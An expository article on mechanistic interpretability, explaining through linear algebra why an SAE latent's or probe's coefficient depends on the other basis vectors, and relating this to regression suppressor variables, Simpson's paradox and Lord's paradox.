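# How the meaning of an interpretable unit depends on the rest of its basis

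## Units, bases and why a coefficient depends on the other vectors

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains neural networks through their internal computations. Researchers break a network's internal state into parts, work out what each part stands for, and trace how the parts together produce an output. A part may be a single neuron, a direction found by a simple classifier, or one entry in a learned list of directions. Any part that is given its own interpretation, usually a short label such as "French text", is called a unit. In most descriptions, however, the number attached to a unit on a given input depends on which other units the description contains. If those other units change, the same unit can measure a different quantity, fire on different inputs and have a different effect when a researcher removes it. This follows from elementary linear algebra,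 and statisticians know a closely related effect in which a variable unrelated to an outcome can improve a regression by cancelling noise in another variable.

### Activation vectors and the units researchers find in them

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each position in the text. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses "native basis" for the description of that point with one axis per neuron. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many do not. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

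One explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the representation of more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input. Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of those axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

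Researchers therefore look for directions in the space as well as for neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction. Adding the direction to an activation vector shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the dot product with the direction (the entries multiplied pair by pair and added up) measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. In this form, the hypothesis uses the same vector for adding and measuring, although the two generally need different vectors.

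To train a linear probe, a researcher first names a concept and collects activation vectors from inputs with and without it. The researcher then trains a weight vector w and a threshold so that w · x is above the threshold when the concept is present. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the concept from the activations, but not that the network uses the direction w, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) cautions about probes in general.

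A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no named concept. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few items on a long list of directions, in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Each index i stands for one latent, the SAE's own kind of unit. The encoder row eᵢ and the offset aᵢ determine on which inputs the latent fires and how strongly. The decoder direction dᵢ is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

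‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

on average over a very large collection of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which drives most coefficients to zero, and λ sets how much error is acceptable in return. Decoder directions usually have length one. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions, with no real gain in sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients on each input. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0.

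Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. After training an SAE, researchers label its latents one at a time. They collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a phrase that fits those inputs. Researchers who label latents this way treat each one as having its own meaning, which a reader could understand without knowing the other latents.

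### Three senses of a unit's meaning

A unit's meaning can be the inputs on which it fires, the direction it adds to the activation vector, or what happens in the model when someone changes its coefficient. For an SAE latent, the encoder row and offset determine which inputs it fires on, the decoder direction is what it adds, and the effect of changing its coefficient depends on what later layers do with that contribution. According to Bricken and colleagues, the units of a useful decomposition have interpretable firing conditions and interpretable downstream effects, and the two interpretations should be consistent.

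The agreement can fail for many latents at once. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the model and a decoder vector that writes into it. They compared each encoder vector with the vectors the model uses to represent input words, and each decoder vector with those it uses to score output words, and counted how many latents picked out a coherent cluster of words in each comparison. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents with a coherent encoder cluster is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network, while the share with a coherent decoder cluster rises from near zero to above 50 per cent at the last layer. A label based on the inputs that activate an early latent may therefore describe accurately what the latent detects but not show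 what it promotes. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same word vectors for input and output, the two shares follow similar curves. The test only catches latents that line up with particular words, so a latent that fails it may still do something definite, such as changing the next layer's attention pattern.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction mathematically. Each feature has a representation vector, which enters the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value. They remark that the separate encoder and decoder weights of SAEs have caused confusion about which set contains the "true" feature vectors. In their framework, each feature has both vectors, which can differ, so there is no need to choose between the sets.

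A researcher can hold a unit's direction constant while changing the other vectors in the basis. Doing so can still change when the unit fires, because firing depends on the unit's coefficient, and the coefficient depends on the other vectors.

### The read-out vector

A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors b₁, …, bₙ in which every vector x can be written in exactly one way:

x = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ

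The numbers c₁, …, cₙ are the coefficients. Suppose that some vector r₁ recovers the first of them, so that r₁ · x = c₁ for every x. Taking the dot product of r₁ with both sides of the equation gives

r₁ · x = c₁(r₁ · b₁) + c₂(r₁ · b₂) + … + cₙ(r₁ · bₙ)

The right-hand side equals c₁ for every choice of coefficients only if r₁ · b₁ = 1 and r₁ · bⱼ = 0 for every other j. These n conditions have exactly one solution, the dual vector of b₁, which is the read-out vector of the first unit.

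Of the n conditions, n − 1 require r₁ to be perpendicular to the other basis vectors, which confines it to a single line. The remaining condition, r₁ · b₁ = 1, is the only one that involves the unit's own vector, and it sets the length and sign of r₁. The line along which the unit is read therefore depends only on the other basis vectors.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the activation vector be x = (3,2). In the basis (1,0), (0,1) its coefficients are 3 and 2. Now keep the first vector and replace the second by (1,1). Since

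(3,2) = 1 · (1,0) + 2 · (1,1)

the coefficients are now 1 and 2. Neither the activation vector nor the first basis vector has changed, yet the first coefficient has dropped from 3 to 1. The read-out vector shows why. In the old basis the read-out of (1,0) had to be perpendicular to (0,1), which made it (1,0) itself. In the new basis it has to be perpendicular to (1,1), which makes it (1,−1). The unit used to report the first entry of x and now reports the first entry minus the second. On the input (2,2) it would have registered 2 before the exchange, and afterwards it registers nothing.

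The second unit's vector moved from (0,1) to (1,1), but its read-out is (0,1) in both bases because the only other basis vector, (1,0), did not change. Comparing the basis vectors would therefore lead someone to conclude that the first unit stayed the same and the second changed, while comparing what each unit measures would lead to the opposite conclusion.

The exception is a basis vector b₁ that is perpendicular to all the others. In that case, b₁ divided by its squared length meets all n conditions, so it is the read-out, and it stays the same as long as the other vectors remain perpendicular to b₁. In three dimensions, take x = (3,2,5) and the basis (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1). Replacing the last two vectors with (0,1,1) and (0,1,−1) changes their coefficients from 2 and 5 to 3.5 and −1.5, but the first coefficient stays at 3. More generally, with b₁ fixed, its read-out depends on the other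 vectors only through the subspace they span, so replacing them with vectors that span the same subspace leaves the first coefficient unchanged. Perpendicularity is a purely geometric separation, however. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* points out that concepts with perpendicular directions may still be logically related, statistically dependent in the data or causally dependent inside the model.

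Between perpendicular and parallel, the effect grows with the overlap. For two vectors of length one whose dot product is ρ, the read-out of the first is

r₁ = (b₁ − ρb₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The read-out vector for b₁ subtracts b₂'s contribution to the measurement. Its length is 1/√(1 − ρ²), and the cosine of its angle with b₁ is √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, the read-out is 30 degrees from b₁ and has a length of about 1.15. The angle and length rise to 64 degrees and 2.3 at ρ = 0.9, and to 82 degrees and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. A longer read-out magnifies errors in x more, so the coefficients of nearly parallel units are sensitive to small errors as well as dependent on each other.

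### Projection as an alternative

A researcher could avoid the dependence by measuring each unit with its own direction. The dot product of (3,2) with (1,0) is 3 whatever the second basis vector is. However, because this calculation leaves out the other vectors, it cannot separate the unit's contribution from theirs. Shi and colleagues split any linear read-out into the signal from the unit itself, the cross-talk from other units and a residual that the description leaves out. In the basis (1,0), (1,1), projecting (3,2) onto (1,0) gives a signal of 1 and cross-talk of 2, while the read-out (1,−1) gives a signal of 1 and no cross-talk.

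The choice between projections and coefficients also affects which changes count as independent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two feature directions entangled when they are not perpendicular, on the grounds that moving along one then also changes the other. That is right if projection defines the features' values. If coefficients define them, adding a multiple of b₁ to x changes c₁ but leaves c₂ unchanged, because r₂ is perpendicular to b₁. But the network's later layers have their own read-outs, which the analyst's choice of basis does not alter. The same paper cites a finding that steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, and redefining the coefficients would not remove that effect.

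Garg and colleagues illustrate separate read-outs with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are far from perpendicular. Each feature's probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so both features can be read without error. They then give a more extreme example, in which features outnumber dimensions and only a few are active at once. They start with a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors, then add the same long vector a* to every representation vector and another long vector b* to every probe vector, with a* and b* nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. The added vectors hardly affect the product of any probe and representation vector, so reading still works. But if a* and b* are three times as long as the original vectors, any two representation vectors have a cosine near 0.9, while a feature's own representation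 and probe vectors have a cosine near 0.1. The construction depends on long vectors. If both kinds of vector must have a length near one, the requirement that their product be about one forces each feature's two vectors to point in nearly the same direction, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

Trained SAEs show signs of the same geometry. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in SAEs trained on dense embeddings, the average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57, or about 55 degrees. The cosine was lower for latents whose directions were closer to another latent's. Dual vectors would show the same pattern, but an encoder vector also has to work with an offset and a ReLU, so neighbouring latents may not be the only cause of the angle.

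### The comparison with partial derivatives

Calculus has a similar effect. For a rectangle with width 3 and height 2, the area grows with the width at a rate of 2 if the height stays fixed. If the perimeter stays fixed instead, the height shrinks by as much as the width grows, so the rate is the height minus the width, which is −1. The width is the same quantity in both cases, but its effect on the area has no definite value or sign until we specify what else stays constant.

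In the rectangle, the variable stays the same and the direction of movement changes, while the first unit in the basis keeps its direction but measures something different. Both effects occur in the (3,2) example. The second coefficient is the second entry of x in either basis, but raising it by one with the first coefficient fixed moves x by (0,1) in the old basis and by (1,1) in the new one. The second unit therefore directly affects whatever a network does with the first entry of x in the new description, but has no influence on it in the old one. An experiment that sets a unit to zero has the same ambiguity, because it also holds the other coefficients fixed.

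### More vectors than dimensions

A dictionary, such as the decoder directions of an SAE, is a set of vectors from which activation vectors are built as sparse sums. It usually contains more vectors than the space has dimensions, in which case linear algebra alone does not determine the coefficients. Shi and colleagues use the example of three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Equal amounts of all three add up to zero, so adding 5 to every coefficient doesn't change the sum. Requiring non-negative coefficients with the smallest possible total makes them unique, because it subtracts the common amount and leaves at most two vectors active. This requirement is an assumption about the data. If the network did sometimes activate all three features equally, the result would be identical to activating none, and no method of reading the activations could tell the two cases apart.

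Bricken and colleagues describe the task as determining a high-dimensional vector from a low-dimensional projection, which is possible only because the high-dimensional vector is sparse. In a basis the coefficients are unique, but here sparsity has to select them, which gives each coefficient another way to depend on the other vectors. If we add a third vector of length one along (3,2), namely (3,2)/√13 or about (0.83, 0.55), to (1,0) and (0,1), the activation vector (3,2) has infinitely many descriptions. The original description uses two vectors, with coefficients 3 and 2 and a total of 5. Another uses only the new vector, with a coefficient of √13, about 3.6. This description is sparser by both the number of active vectors and the total of the coefficients, so one latent replaces two, and the coefficient of (1,0) falls from 3 to 0 on the same input.

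On other inputs the change can be partial or absent. For (3,0) the first latent still has the coefficient 3. For (3,1) the description with the smallest coefficient total combines 1.5 of the first vector with about 1.8 of the new one, which lowers the total from 4 to 3.3. Across all inputs with non-negative entries, the first latent's coefficient is now x₁ − 1.5x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise. A researcher who labelled this latent from its strongest examples would have written "large first entry" before the new vector was added and "large first entry with a small second one" afterwards.

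| Other vectors present | Read-out vector of (1,0) | Coefficient of (1,0) at x = (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 3 |
| (1,1) | (1,−1) | 1 |
| (0,1) and (3,2)/√13, smallest total | (1,−1.5) where it fires | 0 |

The vector (1,−1.5) is itself a dual vector. On inputs where the first and the new latent are active, those two form a basis of the plane, and (1,−1.5) is perpendicular to (3,2). More generally, if the active vectors are linearly independent, least squares gives each latent in a given active set a unique coefficient, and its read-out is perpendicular to the other active directions. A different active set gives different read-outs. A unit's neighbours in a dictionary can therefore change from one input to the next, even though the dictionary stays the same.

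An exact solver can adjust to each input, but an SAE encoder uses the same row for a given latent on every input. Garg and colleagues show how a fixed read-out affects the layer width needed. When at most k features are active at a time, a decoder that searches for the coefficients with the smallest total needs a width that grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. If each feature is read with a single probe vector for all inputs, the necessary width grows almost with k². The ReLU and the offset make an SAE slightly more flexible than a purely linear reader, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that its near-linear encoder is still too weak to find the usual sparse solutions, the only ones for which theorems guarantee uniqueness. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the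 model itself cannot access.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out what such an encoder does instead. They first consider a restricted SAE in which every encoder row equals its decoder direction, all directions have length one and there are no offsets. On a given active set, the encoder then returns the least-squares coefficients only if

(DᵀD − I)z = 0

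where the columns of D are the active directions, I is the identity matrix and z lists the coefficients. If the coefficients on that set vary in every possible way, DᵀD must equal I, which means that the active directions are perpendicular to one another. Directions that never fire together face no such demand. With free encoder rows the pressure on the directions eases, because the ideal row for a latent is its dual vector within the active set. But since different active sets have different duals, one shared row can only approximate them.

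Costa and Tolooshams tested this on SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, trained on the eighth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the restricted version, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together had nearly perpendicular decoder directions. With free encoder rows, many such pairs had decoder directions that pointed partly the same way, while the product of one latent's encoder row with the other's decoder direction stayed near zero. This is consistent with the encoder row being an approximate dual vector, though they note that pairwise measurements cannot establish exact duality on every active set. The overlaps were also substantial. The squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each latent's own contribution and cross terms between pairs, which would vanish if latents that fire together were perpendicular. With free encoder rows, the cross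 terms, counted without regard to sign, came to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the total.

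## Suppressor variables and Simpson's paradox in regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, called predictors. If we write each variable as a vector with one entry per observation, regression finds the weighted sum of the predictor vectors that comes closest to the outcome vector. Each weight, or coefficient, therefore depends on which other predictors are present. Statisticians have known some of the consequences since the end of the nineteenth century. These consequences are easier to follow in regression than in a neural network because the variables have familiar meanings, such as body weight.

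### Two predictors

Take an outcome Y and two predictors, X₁ and X₂, and rescale each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In a regression with a single predictor, the coefficient is then the predictor's correlation with Y. With both predictors, the coefficients are

β₁ = (rY1 − rY2 r12) / (1 − r12²)

β₂ = (rY2 − rY1 r12) / (1 − r12²)

where rY1 and rY2 are the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with the outcome and r12 is their correlation with each other. If all three vectors have length one, β₁ is the dot product of Y with the read-out vector of X₁, and r12 takes the place of ρ.

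Nickerson and Brown (2019) work through five cases with rY1 fixed at .44 in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*. The last column below adds R², the share of the outcome's variance that the two predictors together account for. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) calculate it as rY1β₁ + rY2β₂ in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. X₁ alone has an R² of .44², or .19.

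| Case | rY2 | r12 | β₁ | β₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | .33 | .00 | .44 | .33 | .30 |
| Redundancy | .33 | .60 | .38 | .10 | .20 |
| Reciprocal suppression | −.20 | .60 | .88 | −.73 | .53 |
| Classical suppression | .00 | .60 | .69 | −.41 | .30 |
| Negative suppression | .10 | .60 | .59 | −.26 | .24 |

X₁ has the same correlation with the outcome in every row, but its coefficient ranges from .38 to .88. According to Nickerson and Brown, researchers often expect only independence, where the coefficients equal the correlations, or redundancy, where the predictors overlap and both coefficients shrink. In all three kinds of suppression, β₁ is larger than X₁'s correlation of .44. X₂'s coefficient has the same sign as its correlation in reciprocal suppression, is negative despite a zero correlation in classical suppression, and is negative despite a positive correlation in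 negative suppression. When both predictors correlate positively with the outcome, the weaker one has a negative coefficient if r12 exceeds the smaller of those correlations divided by the larger. In the last row that ratio is .10/.44, or .23, and r12 is .60. In the redundant case the ratio is .75, so both coefficients stay positive.

The signs in the table depend on Nickerson and Brown's convention of scoring the variables so that rY1 is positive and r12 is never negative. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* describes reciprocal suppression as occurring when two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other. Reversing the scale of X₂ turns one description into the other.

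### How an unrelated predictor improves a prediction

In classical suppression, X₂ has no correlation with Y, yet adding it to the regression raises R² from .19 to .30. An independent predictor would need a correlation of .33 with Y to produce the same increase, and a redundant predictor with that correlation would add far less.

Tu and colleagues explain that the additional variance comes from X₁. We can split X₁ into the part that X₂ predicts, 0.6X₂, and a remainder, X₁ − 0.6X₂. The first part is uncorrelated with Y, so it is noise in predicting Y. Subtracting it leaves the covariance with Y at .44 but reduces the predictor's variance from 1 to 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.8. The correlation with Y therefore rises from .44 to .44/0.8 = .55, and the share of Y's variance explained is .55², or .30.

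The coefficients come from the same subtraction. The best multiple of the remainder is .44/.64, or .69, and

.69(X₁ − 0.6X₂) = .69X₁ − .41X₂

Across all observations, Y neither rises nor falls with X₂. The coefficient of −.41 only removes noise from X₁.

A variable that works like X₂ is called a suppressor variable. Tu and colleagues credit Paul Horst with first exploring the effect, in educational research in 1941. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may still need to adjust a person's reading for their age.

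In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, Arah (2008) objects to using R² to choose the variables in a regression, because its expected value can rise even when researchers add unrelated ones. This happens because the regression fits chance patterns in a limited sample. A suppressor's contribution would remain with unlimited data, since it follows from the correlations among the variables. But it only improves prediction, and Arah argues more broadly that no measure of fit can show whether a coefficient describes a cause.

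### Leaving a variable out

Suppose a researcher leaves X₁ out and regresses Y on X₂ alone. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, calls this the short regression and the one with both predictors the long regression. Their coefficients are related by

short coefficient of X₂ = β₂ + β₁δ

where β₁ and β₂ come from the long regression and δ is the slope of X₁ on X₂, meaning the average change in X₁ that goes with a one-unit increase in X₂.

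The proof takes a few lines. The long regression gives Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + e, where e is the prediction error. Regressing X₁ on X₂ gives X₁ = δX₂ + u, where u is the part of X₁ that X₂ does not predict. Substituting for X₁,

Y = (β₂ + β₁δ)X₂ + (β₁u + e)

Least squares leaves an error uncorrelated with the predictors, so neither u nor e correlates with X₂. The first bracket is therefore the coefficient of the short regression, and the second is its error. Ding calls this "a pure linear algebra fact", since the proof assumes nothing about how the data arose. Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula. For the classical suppressor in the table, it gives a short-regression coefficient of −.41 + .69 × .60, which is zero apart from rounding.

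Ding also compares it with the chain rule in calculus. In the earlier rectangle example, the indirect term β₁δ corresponds to the width times the change in height, 3 × (−1). Fixing the perimeter instead of the height adds this term, which lowers the rate from 2 to −1.

Tu and colleagues provide a larger example, with simulated data on the birth weight, current weight and systolic blood pressure of 1,000 adult men. In a regression on birth weight alone, blood pressure rises by 1.861 mmHg per kilogram of birth weight. When current weight is added as a predictor, the coefficient of birth weight becomes −3.708. Current weight itself has a coefficient of 0.465, and each extra kilogram at birth goes with 11.976 more kilograms in adulthood. The formula connects these numbers:

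1.861 = −3.708 + 0.465 × 11.976

Low birth weight therefore appears to protect against high blood pressure in one regression and to raise the risk in the other, although both use data from the same men.

The two regressions give the retained variable the same coefficient if the omitted variable has a coefficient of zero in the long regression or is uncorrelated with the retained variable. The second condition corresponds to a basis vector being perpendicular to the others. Calling the difference "omitted variable bias", as econometricians do, implies that the long regression is right, but the formula holds whichever coefficient the researcher wants.

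### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association between two variables disappears or reverses when a third variable divides the data into groups. A well-known case comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared treatments for kidney stones. The treatments included open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

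| Patients | Success with open surgery | Success with percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the other treatment for both large and small stones, but a lower rate overall. Each treatment's overall rate is an average of its rates for large and small stones, weighted by the number of patients with each. Large stones were harder to treat, and about 75 per cent of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with 23 per cent of the other patients.

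The omitted-variable formula reproduces the reversal. With percutaneous nephrolithotomy coded as 1 and open surgery as 0, the short regression, which omits stone size, shows a 4.6 percentage point advantage for the percutaneous method. The long regression, which includes stone size, shows a 5.4 point disadvantage. In the long regression, the success rate is 19.04 points higher for small stones, and the proportion of patients with small stones was 0.523 higher in the percutaneous group. Adding the product of these two numbers, about 10.0 points, to the long-regression coefficient of −5.4 gives the short-regression coefficient of 4.6.

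Nickerson and Brown use these data to argue that a reversal of this kind is negative suppression. Treatment correlates .52 with stone size and .06 with success, and stone size correlates .20 with success. The treatment's coefficient must change sign because .52 is larger than the ratio of .06 to .20, which is .30. They report a standardised coefficient of −.23 after adjustment. The change of sign is correct, but the counts give a coefficient of about −.07.

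They also equate a weak form of the paradox with classical suppression. Edward Simpson's 1951 example has this form. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, so treatment had no overall association with death. Among men, however, 38 per cent of the treated and 43 per cent of the untreated died, and among women the figures were 56 and 60 per cent.

The strong form and negative suppression do not match exactly. Knaeble and Chan (2018), in *Odds are the sign is right*, prove that a reversal in both groups always changes the sign of the regression coefficient, but the sign can also change without one. In their simulations, only about 20 per cent of the random tables that met the condition for a change of sign showed a reversal in both groups. The regression's single treatment coefficient averages over the groups, so if the treatment's effect differs between them,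 the coefficient can change sign while the association in one group keeps its original direction. If the effect is the same in both groups, the two conditions coincide.

Knaeble and Chan also cite an estimate that about one in sixty random tables shows the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) questions how much such figures reveal about real data, which researchers can divide in many ways. It also explains that a reversal is impossible if the third variable has no correlation with the treatment. The groups then have the same weights in both averages, so a treatment that does better in every group also does better overall. Randomly assigning patients to treatments makes this correlation approximately zero in large samples.

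### The dispute over Lord's paradox

Tu and colleagues argued that suppression, Simpson's paradox and Lord's paradox are the same phenomenon, with different names for different types of variable. They demonstrated this with the 1,000 simulated men. When all three variables are continuous, the change from 1.861 to −3.708 is an example of suppression. Dividing every variable into "high" and "low" produces Simpson's paradox. High blood pressure was more common among men with a high birth weight (36.2 per cent) than among those with a low one (27.2 per cent). But when men of similar current weight were compared, it was less common among those with a high birth weight, both in men weighing up to 90 kg (19.9 against 23.1 per cent) and in heavier men (55.0 against 56.9 per cent). Dividing only birth weight into categories produces what they called Lord's paradox. Men with a high birth weight had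 an average blood pressure 2.49 mmHg higher than men with a low one before adjustment for current weight, and 2.94 mmHg lower after it.

Nickerson and Brown accept that Simpson's paradox is a form of suppression but deny that Lord's paradox is. Frederic Lord's 1967 example concerned a university that weighs its students in September and June to study the effect of its diet. The students' change in weight does not differ significantly between men and women. But in a regression that predicts June weight from sex and September weight, men are heavier in June than women who started at the same weight. Nickerson and Brown show that analysing the change amounts to predicting June weight with the coefficient of September weight fixed at 1, whereas an ordinary regression estimates that coefficient from the data. In their view, the results differ because the two analyses address different questions.

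They support this with ten invented observations, five in each of two groups. Each observation has a score before and after some period. The average gain is zero in both groups, but the second group's final score is 20 points higher when the initial score is held fixed. (Their text swaps the two results.) The correlations among group, initial score and final score are all strongly positive and meet none of the conditions for suppression.

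In *Response to*, Gilthorpe and Tu (2020) concede that Lord's original comparison is not mathematically identical to the other paradoxes. But they point out that in 1969 Lord considered cases where the two measurements are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. In those cases the choice is whether to adjust for the third variable, as with birth weight and blood pressure. They argue that the real question in all three paradoxes is whether the adjustment is valid and meaningful.

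They may have conceded too much. As they note themselves, subtracting the initial score from the outcome does not alter the group's coefficient in a regression that already includes the initial score. We can therefore use the gain as the outcome in both analyses of the ten observations. The short regression gives the group a coefficient of 0. The long regression gives it a coefficient of 20 and the initial score a coefficient of −0.5. The groups' average initial scores differ by 40 points, and

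0 = 20 + (−0.5) × 40

In classical suppression, a predictor uncorrelated with the outcome gains a nonzero coefficient when another predictor is added to the regression. Nickerson and Brown find no suppression in Lord's paradox because they take the final score as the outcome. Whether Lord's paradox belongs with suppression and Simpson's paradox therefore depends on which outcome the comparison uses.

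### Which variables to adjust for

The algebra connects the coefficients 1.861 and −3.708, but does not show which of them describes the effect of birth weight on blood pressure. Arah and Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argue that only causal assumptions can settle this. In Pearl's example, 50 per cent of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 40 per cent of those who do not take it. Among men, the recovery rates are 60 per cent with the drug and 70 per cent without it, and among women they are 20 and 30 per cent. Gender may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers, while the drug does not change anyone's gender. The separate figures for men and women are therefore the correct ones to use, and they show that the drug is harmful.

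Now suppose the same numbers come from grouping patients by their blood pressure after treatment, and the drug helps partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove that part of the benefit, so the combined figures are correct and the drug helps. No statistical test could distinguish the two situations, because the data are identical.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then traces every path between the treatment and the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. Paths that follow the arrows from treatment to outcome carry the treatment's effect. Paths that begin with an arrow into the treatment can carry an association that the treatment does not cause, such as one due to gender. A set of variables is suitable if the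 treatment affects none of them and together they block every path that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

Holding a common cause fixed blocks a path that runs through it. But if two arrows on a path meet at a variable, the path is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable opens it. For example, the results of two coin tosses are independent. But if we know that at least one coin landed on tails and then see that one shows heads, we can infer that the other shows tails.

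Arah applies this reasoning to birth weight, using several diagrams, any of which could have produced the correlations Tu and colleagues used. If birth weight influences current weight, which in turn influences blood pressure, then adjusting for current weight removes part of the effect, and the unadjusted coefficient gives the total effect. If an unmeasured factor, perhaps genetic, influences both birth weight and current weight, and current weight influences blood pressure, the adjusted coefficient is correct. In another diagram, current weight shares one unmeasured cause with birth weight and a different one with blood pressure. Two arrows then meet at current weight, so adjusting for it would introduce bias.

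Current weight comes after birth weight in all of these cases, so the order of events cannot determine whether to adjust for current weight. Gilthorpe and Tu rely on that order in their reply. They treat coming before the exposure as a reason to adjust for a variable and coming after it as a reason not to, unless the aim is to isolate a direct effect. Arah's diagrams with unmeasured causes are exceptions to this rule.

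Adjusting for more variables is not necessarily safer. Pearl describes a diagram with five additional variables in which adjusting for them one at a time can reverse the association at every step, and the correct answer alternates between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. In an imaginary study, students who smoke might have higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades at every age, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income.

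Some philosophers dispute Pearl's claim that people find the reversal surprising because they interpret associations as causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues with two bags of marbles. In each bag, red is more common among the big marbles than among the small ones, but pouring the bags together can reverse this. The reversal is still surprising, although no causes are involved. This objection is about why the paradox surprises people, and it doesn't provide another way to choose the variables for estimating an effect.

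Without causal assumptions, a regression coefficient still has a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the other predictors in the model. *Long Story Short* (2021) uses a standard result to express the coefficient as the slope of the outcome on the part of a predictor that the others cannot account for. The figure of −3.708 therefore describes how blood pressure varies with the part of birth weight that current weight does not predict. Tu and colleagues point out that a researcher could also adjust for current height, or for weight at the age of one or two, and that the supposed direct effect of birth weight would differ with each choice. Adding height would change the comparison from men of the same weight to men of the same weight and height.

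## Why a probe's weights differ from the direction of its concept

A linear probe works like a regression whose predictors are the entries of an activation vector. Its weights therefore depend on one another as regression coefficients do, and an entry unrelated to the concept can have a large weight. Researchers often treat the weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept, and some add it to activation vectors to steer the model. In a 2014 study of linear models in brain imaging, Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed why the weight vector and the concept's direction can differ. They distinguished the filter, the weight vector that best reads a concept, from the pattern, the direction in which the measurements move when the concept changes.

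### A suppressor in two variables

Haufe and colleagues used an example with two measured variables, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, restate:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

A classifier has to recover a signal that is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The input x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise without the signal. On its own, x₂ is useless, and noise limits the accuracy of a classifier that uses only x₁. The weights (1, −1) cancel the noise, so x₁ − x₂ equals the signal exactly. In regression, x₂ is called a classical suppressor.

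These weights are the read-out vector (1,−1) from the earlier two-vector example, because each measurement is a sum of the same two vectors:

x = signal · (1,0) + noise · (1,1)

When the signal changes, x moves along (1,0), so (1,0) is the pattern. The filter is 45 degrees away from it because the filter also has to remove the noise.

The noise in two real measurements is rarely identical. Wilming and colleagues therefore give it a standard deviation of s₁ in x₁ and s₂ in x₂, with a correlation of c, and assume that it follows a Gaussian distribution. The best estimate of the noise in x₁ is then (c s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁. Its weights have the ratio

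w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

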